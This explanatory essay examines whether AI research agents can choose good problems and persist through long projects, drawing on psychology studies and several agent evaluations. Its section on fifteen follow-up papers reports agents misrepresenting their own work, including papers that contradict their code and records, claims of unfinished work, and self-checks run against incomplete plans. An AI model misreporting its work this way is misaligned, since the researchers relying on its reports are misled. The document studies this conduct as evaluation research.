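The evidence from science is looser. Hayes describes the Westinghouse Science Talent Search, which chose 40 American high school students a year for projects they had started themselves. The 1,520 students chosen between 1942 and 1979 included five future Nobel laureates and two winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics. But students who start ambitious projects at school are probably also unusually able and hard-working, so to show that choosing a problem mattered, we would need to compare them with equally able students picked by written tests.

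### Is finding a problem a separate skill?

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought that creativity was ordinary problem solving. He and his colleagues supported this view with BACON, a program that rediscovered scientific laws from data. According to Hayes, BACON considers the ratio of two quantities if they rise together and their product if one rises while the other falls. It also looks for any combination that stays constant.

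These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to go round, P. Here D and P are measured relative to the Earth's:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

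Csikszentmihalyi objected that BACON's programmers had turned a discovered problem into a presented one. They gave it two columns of numbers because they already knew that a law connected them, and a bright high school student with the same columns could find the law too. Simon replied that scientists also use ordinary rules to find problems, such as watching for results that violate their expectations. When the biochemist Hans Krebs took up a new academic post, designing a research programme was just the next problem to solve. Csikszentmihalyi answered that many academics face that problem and few solve it creatively.

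The objection is a good reason to doubt BACON as evidence, but it doesn't show that choosing problems requires a special ability. Hayes suggests that people may find problems through deep knowledge of a field, analogies from other fields and skill at noticing faults in existing work. If so, language models may already have some of what is needed, since they were trained on text from many fields. But Hayes calls these suggestions speculative, and Csikszentmihalyi points out that after 17 years of training in solving problems, few graduate students find an important new one.

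### Research ideas before and after execution

Two studies by Si and colleagues come closer to testing how well language models choose what to work on. In the first, experts reviewed written research ideas without knowing whether another expert or a model had produced them. The model generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, and the system around it removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts'.

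For the second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from both sources. They assigned the ideas at random, and each researcher spent more than 100 hours on one and wrote a short paper about the results. Reviewers then scored the papers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average change in score from the written idea to the finished paper:

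| Measure | Model's ideas | Researchers' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the researchers' ideas on all four measures. The average effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13 for the model's ideas and from 4.83 to 4.78 for the researchers' ideas. The researchers' ideas therefore finished ahead, but the final gap of 0.65 was not statistically significant. The study shows that the model's ideas lost their lead, but it is weaker evidence that they ended up worse.

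Random assignment makes it unlikely that the researchers' ideas went to more capable people. Si and colleagues also found that changes people made to the ideas while working on them were not the cause. A more likely explanation is that reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether a method will work, while reviewers of a paper can see the results. The model was apparently better at writing ideas that sounded effective than at finding effective ones. This is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks like TASTE, which rely on opinions of written proposals.

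The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models in 2026 can predict a good deal about an experiment's outcome, and a model with that skill could discard many ideas that only sound good. No one will know whether the gap has closed without a new study of the same kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had less to choose than a researcher normally does, because Si and colleagues supplied the topics.

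### Systems that choose their own question

Some AI systems carry out the whole research process, from the idea to the finished paper. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the company Sakana AI. The researchers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. That paper reported that a method for making neural networks generalise better had not worked. People had given the system the workshop's theme and picked the three papers from a larger number, so they helped choose the problem both before and after the system did its work.

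When such a system writes a weak paper, it is hard to tell whether the idea was poor or the system carried out a good idea badly. To separate the two, researchers could have both people and agents carry out the same set of ideas, some from people and some from models. If the models' ideas did badly whoever carried them out, the ideas would be at fault. Si and colleagues ran the half of this experiment in which people carry out all the ideas.

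A direct test of problem selection would also let agents and researchers choose their own questions within a field, given the same budget. No established benchmark seems to do this and then follow the questions through to results. In the benchmark from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists supply the research direction and agents only pursue it. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the overall spread of models' ideas with that of ideas in published papers. This can show whether models favour different kinds of question from people, but not whether those questions are better or worse.

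One obstacle is the time it takes to test ideas. The researchers in Si and colleagues' study spent more than 4,300 hours trying 43 ideas once each, which is more than two years of full-time work for one person. Even then, a single attempt can't show whether a particular idea was good, because someone else might have made it work.

### Open problems in mathematics

AI has recently solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies limits on how well any efficient program can approximate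 the best answer to many optimisation problems.

These results required much more than a typical benchmark task does. Nobody had a reference solution or knew whether the problems were within reach. But people had posed both questions and judged them important long before the models tried them. Erdős published the unit distance conjecture in 1946, and mathematicians' attention over the next 80 years established its importance.

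Solving a famous problem can also involve finding new ones along the way. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, as saying that the proof invents a completely new construction. A model that can do this must be able to set itself useful intermediate goals. But it can choose those goals by how they serve the final one, and a mathematician opening up a new field has no such guide.

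Using AI to attempt many problems may also reduce the need for some kinds of judgement. A mathematician with time for three problems a year has to guess which ones are feasible. A company that can run a model on hundreds of open problems can publish whatever the model solves without guessing first. Someone still has to decide which questions matter, though mathematicians have already done that for well-known conjectures.

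### A disputed enzyme discovery

It is harder to tell who chose the question when the goal is less precise than a conjecture. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. If the agents themselves had decided what to look for and which result to follow up, this would be good evidence that they can choose problems.

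Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to The New York Times in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

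Both sides could be right about the facts they can know. Two groups that search the same databases for systems like CRISPR may well find the same one, and a few sentences of instructions from a biologist could have narrowed the search enormously. The final result looks the same in each case, so to tell who chose the direction, outsiders would need the instructions people gave the agents, any corrections they made during the search, and the candidates that the agents or the biologists considered and dropped.

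## Persistence and changing course in long projects

A research question may take months to answer, and many early attempts will fail. Persistence here means sustained, well-directed effort over the whole project, including recovering from failure and changing course. Someone who spends a year on a hopeless method has worked hard but hasn't been persistent in this sense. An eight-hour task reveals little about persistence, because most people can concentrate for a day when they know the result matters.

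### People at their best and in ordinary weeks

Psychologists distinguish between maximum performance, which is what people achieve at their best, and typical performance, which is what they achieve in ordinary weeks. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the distinction to jobs in a 1988 study of supermarket cashiers. As Klehe and Anderson explain in *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007), people come close to their maximum when they know someone is assessing them, accept an instruction to do their best, and only have to sustain the effort for a short time. Nearly everyone tries hard under these conditions, so differences in results mostly reflect ability. In ordinary weeks, the differences also reflect what people choose to work on, how hard they try and how long they keep trying.

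A work sample test meets all three conditions for maximum performance, but the supervisors' ratings that employers want to predict mostly reflect typical performance. Beus and Whitman's meta-analysis, *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012), estimates the correlation between the two at 0.42. By the formula used earlier for hiring tests, someone in the top half for maximum performance has about a 64% chance of being in the top half for typical performance.

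A test that perfectly measured only maximum performance would therefore correlate with typical performance at about 0.42. The estimate for work samples, 0.33, isn't far below that. The correlation between maximum and typical performance also varied with task complexity and study setting, so it could be higher or lower for research.

Ability matters more when people try their hardest. A 1993 study of cashiers by DuBois, Sackett and colleagues found that general mental ability predicted their top speed slightly better than their everyday speed. Klehe and Anderson tested why with 138 students, who spent an hour and a half looking up computer parts on two retailers' websites. The task was deliberately tedious, and eight other students gave up before the end. In the part of the session designed to bring out maximum performance, students tried harder, and their results depended less on differences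 in effort and more on skill.

Even a test that lasts a week may mainly measure maximum performance. In *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, Klehe and Latham (2008) had business students rate how well their classmates worked in teams over a term and during one five-day period. Tests of ability and measures of motivation both predicted the term ratings, but only ability predicted the five-day ratings. The motivation measures came from interviews with only 79 of the 167 students.

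There is little evidence of this kind. Klehe and Latham quote Sackett's 2007 warning that few studies had directly measured how closely typical and maximum performance are related. Field studies often measured the two in different ways or at different times, and a short laboratory study can't measure long-term performance.

### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) used reviewers' scores to compare early-career scientists who had narrowly missed an R01, a research grant from the US National Institutes of Health, with those who had narrowly won one. The applications dated from 1990 to 2005, according to Northwestern University's *Science proves that what doesn’t kill you makes you stronger* (2019). The two groups had almost equally good scores, so luck probably explained much of the difference between winning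 and losing.

Among scientists who stayed in science, those who had narrowly missed a grant later did better than those who had narrowly won one. Failure may have made them better scientists. It may also be that more of the weaker scientists left after a rejection, which would raise the average of those who remained even if nobody had improved.

Suppose the two groups start with the same distribution of ability. If the weakest tenth of the rejected scientists leave and all the winners stay, the remaining rejected scientists will be about 0.2 standard deviations better on average than the winners. If a random tenth leave instead, there will be no average difference.

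Wang and colleagues conclude that the advantage seems too large for this kind of selection to explain, and that the setback appears to have improved the performance of those who persevered. That conclusion is less secure than the original comparison, because luck largely decided who was just above or below the line, but people's own circumstances and choices decided who stayed. It also doesn't cover the scientists who left, some of whom might have done excellent work with the grant.

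The review scores were nearly the same for both groups, so they could not have predicted the later difference. An employer who tests applicants for a day has a similar problem, since the test will not show how someone responds to losing a year's funding.

### Two research questions, six days each

AI agents don't get bored or lose their funding, but they can still stop too early or stick with a bad approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) looked for such problems with shadow evaluations based on two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The graders had written the papers and had spent months on the same questions.

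The first paper, which Kirgis and colleagues call Personas, asked whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing the numbers inside the model. The second concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design a detector that would raise an alarm when new data made such a model less accurate, but would ignore harmless changes.

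Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 of model credits, additional credits for GPUs, and access to the internet. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference. The authors of the original papers then graded the results:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
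| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Model credits spent | Just over a third | About 40% |

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and wrote programs to reproduce their results. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The only technical obstacle that needed human help was a fault in OpenClaw. The researchers who wrote the original papers were also impressed by the agents' literature reviews, and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones they had started with.

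### How the agents changed course

When those hypotheses ran into difficulty, both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours. The Personas agent had planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods, but settled on the first method after only five hours because it gave some basic positive results. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to argue that no detector of the kind it was seeking could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

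Many of the experiments behind these decisions were too small, or used artificial data. If a small experiment has only a 30% chance of showing that a good idea works, a researcher who tries each idea once will discard 70% of the good ones. With a larger experiment that has an 80% chance, the researcher would discard only 20%. Both agents began with their most ambitious ideas, so rejecting ideas too easily left them with the least interesting ones.

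The agents could also send drafts for criticism to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside reviewing tools. In about fifteen rounds, the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. David Africa, one of the graders, said that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

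It isn't clear that the AI reviewer could recognise good research. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate. Even so, the agents could have treated repeated rejection as a reason to start again. They could give the question to a fresh copy of the model with no record of the failed approaches, but rarely did. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before a deadline, shortly after another rejection.

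### Limits of the shadow evaluations

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents can answer research questions, and a different pair of questions might have suited the agents better. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. They also judged six days' work by the standards of a conference where people submit months of work. No researcher attempted either question in six days, so we don't know what grade a person would have received. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had made no progress, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results.

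The study's core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They acknowledge this could have affected which papers they chose and how they read the logs. They published reviews and logs for others to check, and recruited collaborators with other views. Those collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got locked into their early beliefs.

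The results also depend on the scaffold. The fault in OpenClaw forced a reset 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and each reset lost some of the agent's working context. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because both runs failed in the same ways. The TabPFN run got the lower grade, but with only two runs that could easily be chance. A commenter on the team's essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argued that tracking a budget and deciding when to stop exploring seem like tasks for the scaffold, so a better scaffold might improve the results without a better model.

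To check this, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Whenever the agent stopped with time and money left, a program sent it a new AI review and restarted it. The agent still made no original contribution, and its experiments were too small. However, it found a real dataset, while the earlier agents had mostly used artificial data.

Sol made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. Most of it went on trying different hypotheses, and only a few hundred dollars remained when Sol began writing the paper. Opus 4.8 left most of its money unspent, yet neither agent ran large enough experiments on a promising idea. Both therefore divided their effort poorly, and making them work longer might not have helped. Kirgis and colleagues also predicted that more time would have produced a longer paper with the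 same central faults.

### Fifteen follow-up papers

Lee and colleagues tested more agents on more questions in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, suggested 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. One question was how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate. About half the problems were exploratory like this one, with no single number to improve.

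Nine agents attempted each problem, starting from the original paper, its code and its data. They had no time limit. If an agent stopped before it judged its work complete, the researchers restarted it, up to five times. An AI judge then checked whether each submission was honest, complete and good enough for the scientist who had set the problem.

None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, and in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the agent's records. In 68, the agent claimed work in the paper that it had never finished.

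| Agent | Passed the integrity check | Conditions for the problem met, on average | Met at least 90% of the scientist's success conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 84% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 75% | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 80% | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 71% | 2 of 15 |
| Five other agents | 0 of 15 each | 44% to 67% | 0 of 15 each |

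The total of zero is partly due to strict scoring, since missing one condition fails a submission. If an agent had an 84% chance of meeting each of 30 independent conditions, it would meet them all only about 0.5% of the time. Some conditions concerned record-keeping, such as saving a dated plan before running the experiments, and 128 submissions lacked adequate files or records. The agents did know all the conditions in advance, but no scientist attempted the problems under the same rules, so we can't tell how many human submissions would have passed.

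GPT-6 Astra, the agent with the best results, was also the automated judge. It graded each submission four times, and Lee and colleagues took the majority verdict on each condition. This reduces random errors, but not any bias toward work like its own. Astra's lead is therefore less certain than the finding that most agents' papers were unreliable.

The integrity results seem to conflict with the shadow evaluations, in which Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results. Opus 4.8, the main model in that study, failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check on all 15 of their problems. The standards differed, because Lee and colleagues' check could fail a paper for a single number that didn't match the records. The scaffold may also have helped in the shadow evaluations, where the main agent was told to double-check its helpers' work and caught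 five cases in which they had invented or misreported results.

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to find out why the agents fell short. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted its own work after too lenient a check. Fable 5, for example, planned to test four mathematical functions at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. In its final check, it used that incomplete schedule and confirmed that all 41 scheduled runs had finished.

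In 34 of the runs, an agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and carried on anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that its new method for modelling materials had missed its targets and tried many times to improve it. It then wrote a paper reporting the shortcomings instead of trying another approach. Agents behaved in much the same way in the shadow evaluations, although the agents here had no deadline.

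Longer runs were no better. DeepSeek's V4 Pro typically ran for 19.5 hours and met about half of the conditions for its problems, while Sol typically ran for 2.9 hours and met three quarters. That comparison mostly shows that Sol is the stronger agent. Lee and colleagues also compared each agent's longer runs with its own shorter ones and found almost no relationship between running time and results. But those runs were on different problems, and if the agents took longer on harder problems, that could have hidden some benefit from the extra time.

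### Working for as long as asked

A better way to see what agents do with extra time is to give the same agent the same task with different amounts of time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) did this in *AgentTime* with 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. They ran each task at three lengths, the longest typically 16 times the shortest, and told the agent how long the period was and to work for all of it. The agent could check a clock and could stop at any time.

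| Agent | Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times |

Fable 5.1 usually took about as long as the task needed, however long it was told to work. It tended to run over on the shortest requests and stop early on the longest. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the scaffolds of Fable 5.1 and Astra on some of the tasks, the choice of scaffold made much less difference than the choice of model. A better scaffold might still help an agent manage its time.

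Ending on time doesn't show that an agent used the time well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 of Astra's on-time runs on tasks that involved using tools. In 11 of them, Astra was still improving its result or running a necessary job near the end. In another 24, it was rechecking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. In the remaining 14, it had apparently finished and put itself to sleep until the time was up.

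Each of the three agents scored higher on only about a quarter of tasks when asked to work for the longest time instead of the shortest, and scored the same on nearly two thirds. One reason is that many of the tasks, such as exam questions, leave nothing to do once the answer is right. But on one office task, Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

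Fable 5.1 also responded much more to the instruction on open-ended tasks, such as optimising a program, where there is always something left to improve. When asked to work 16 times as long, it worked about 8.5 times as long on those tasks and only about 1.6 times as long on the others. The study provides little evidence about how agents would use a week, because only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours and each agent ran each task once per request.

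### Long runs with a clear score

Agents have done much better on some other long projects. Kirgis and colleagues list several in which the goal was measurable. Agents from the company Prime Intellect searched for ways to train a small language model faster, and beat the human baseline. At Anthropic, a team of agents improved a method for training strong models under the supervision of weaker ones, and outperformed people in a limited comparison. Members of Kirgis's team had also used OpenClaw with an older model, Opus 4.6, to build and release an iPhone app.

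The agents' success on these projects suggests that they don't generally lack persistence. They sometimes stop early even when they have a score to improve. On PostTrainBench, for example, the researchers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up. But such prompts are easy to automate, and neither restarts nor unlimited time was enough on the open-ended questions.

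A clear score makes it much easier to decide when to change course, because an agent can see which changes don't help and undo them. An AI reviewer's score of 3 out of 10 shows that a paper is weak, but not whether it needs a better experiment or a different idea. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of research taste, withholding the scoring method roughly halved one model's efficiency, though on only four tasks.

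A score also allows the scaffold to automate some of the persistence. In several of the successful projects, an outer program tested many changes, kept the ones that scored better and discarded the rest, so the agents didn't have to recognise that an approach had failed. In an open-ended project without such a score, the agent has to make that judgement itself.

The lack of a clear score therefore probably explains more of the difference than a lack of persistence does, but it can't explain all of it. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI test in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned. The models didn't improve, although they could presumably see how each game turned out. When a result arrives only at the end of a long game, it's hard to tell which of many decisions was wrong, and research results often have the same problem. In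 Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, Fable 5.1 had a score to aim at and still gave up on a method that other researchers had made work.

The successful projects also differed from the failures in difficulty, model and scaffold, so comparing them can't separate these causes. A better experiment would give agents the same research question with and without a reliable score. Half of the agents in each group would stop when they chose, and a program would keep restarting the other half until their budget ran out. If restarts helped only the agents with a score, that would suggest that the agents without one mainly lacked a way to tell which approaches to abandon.
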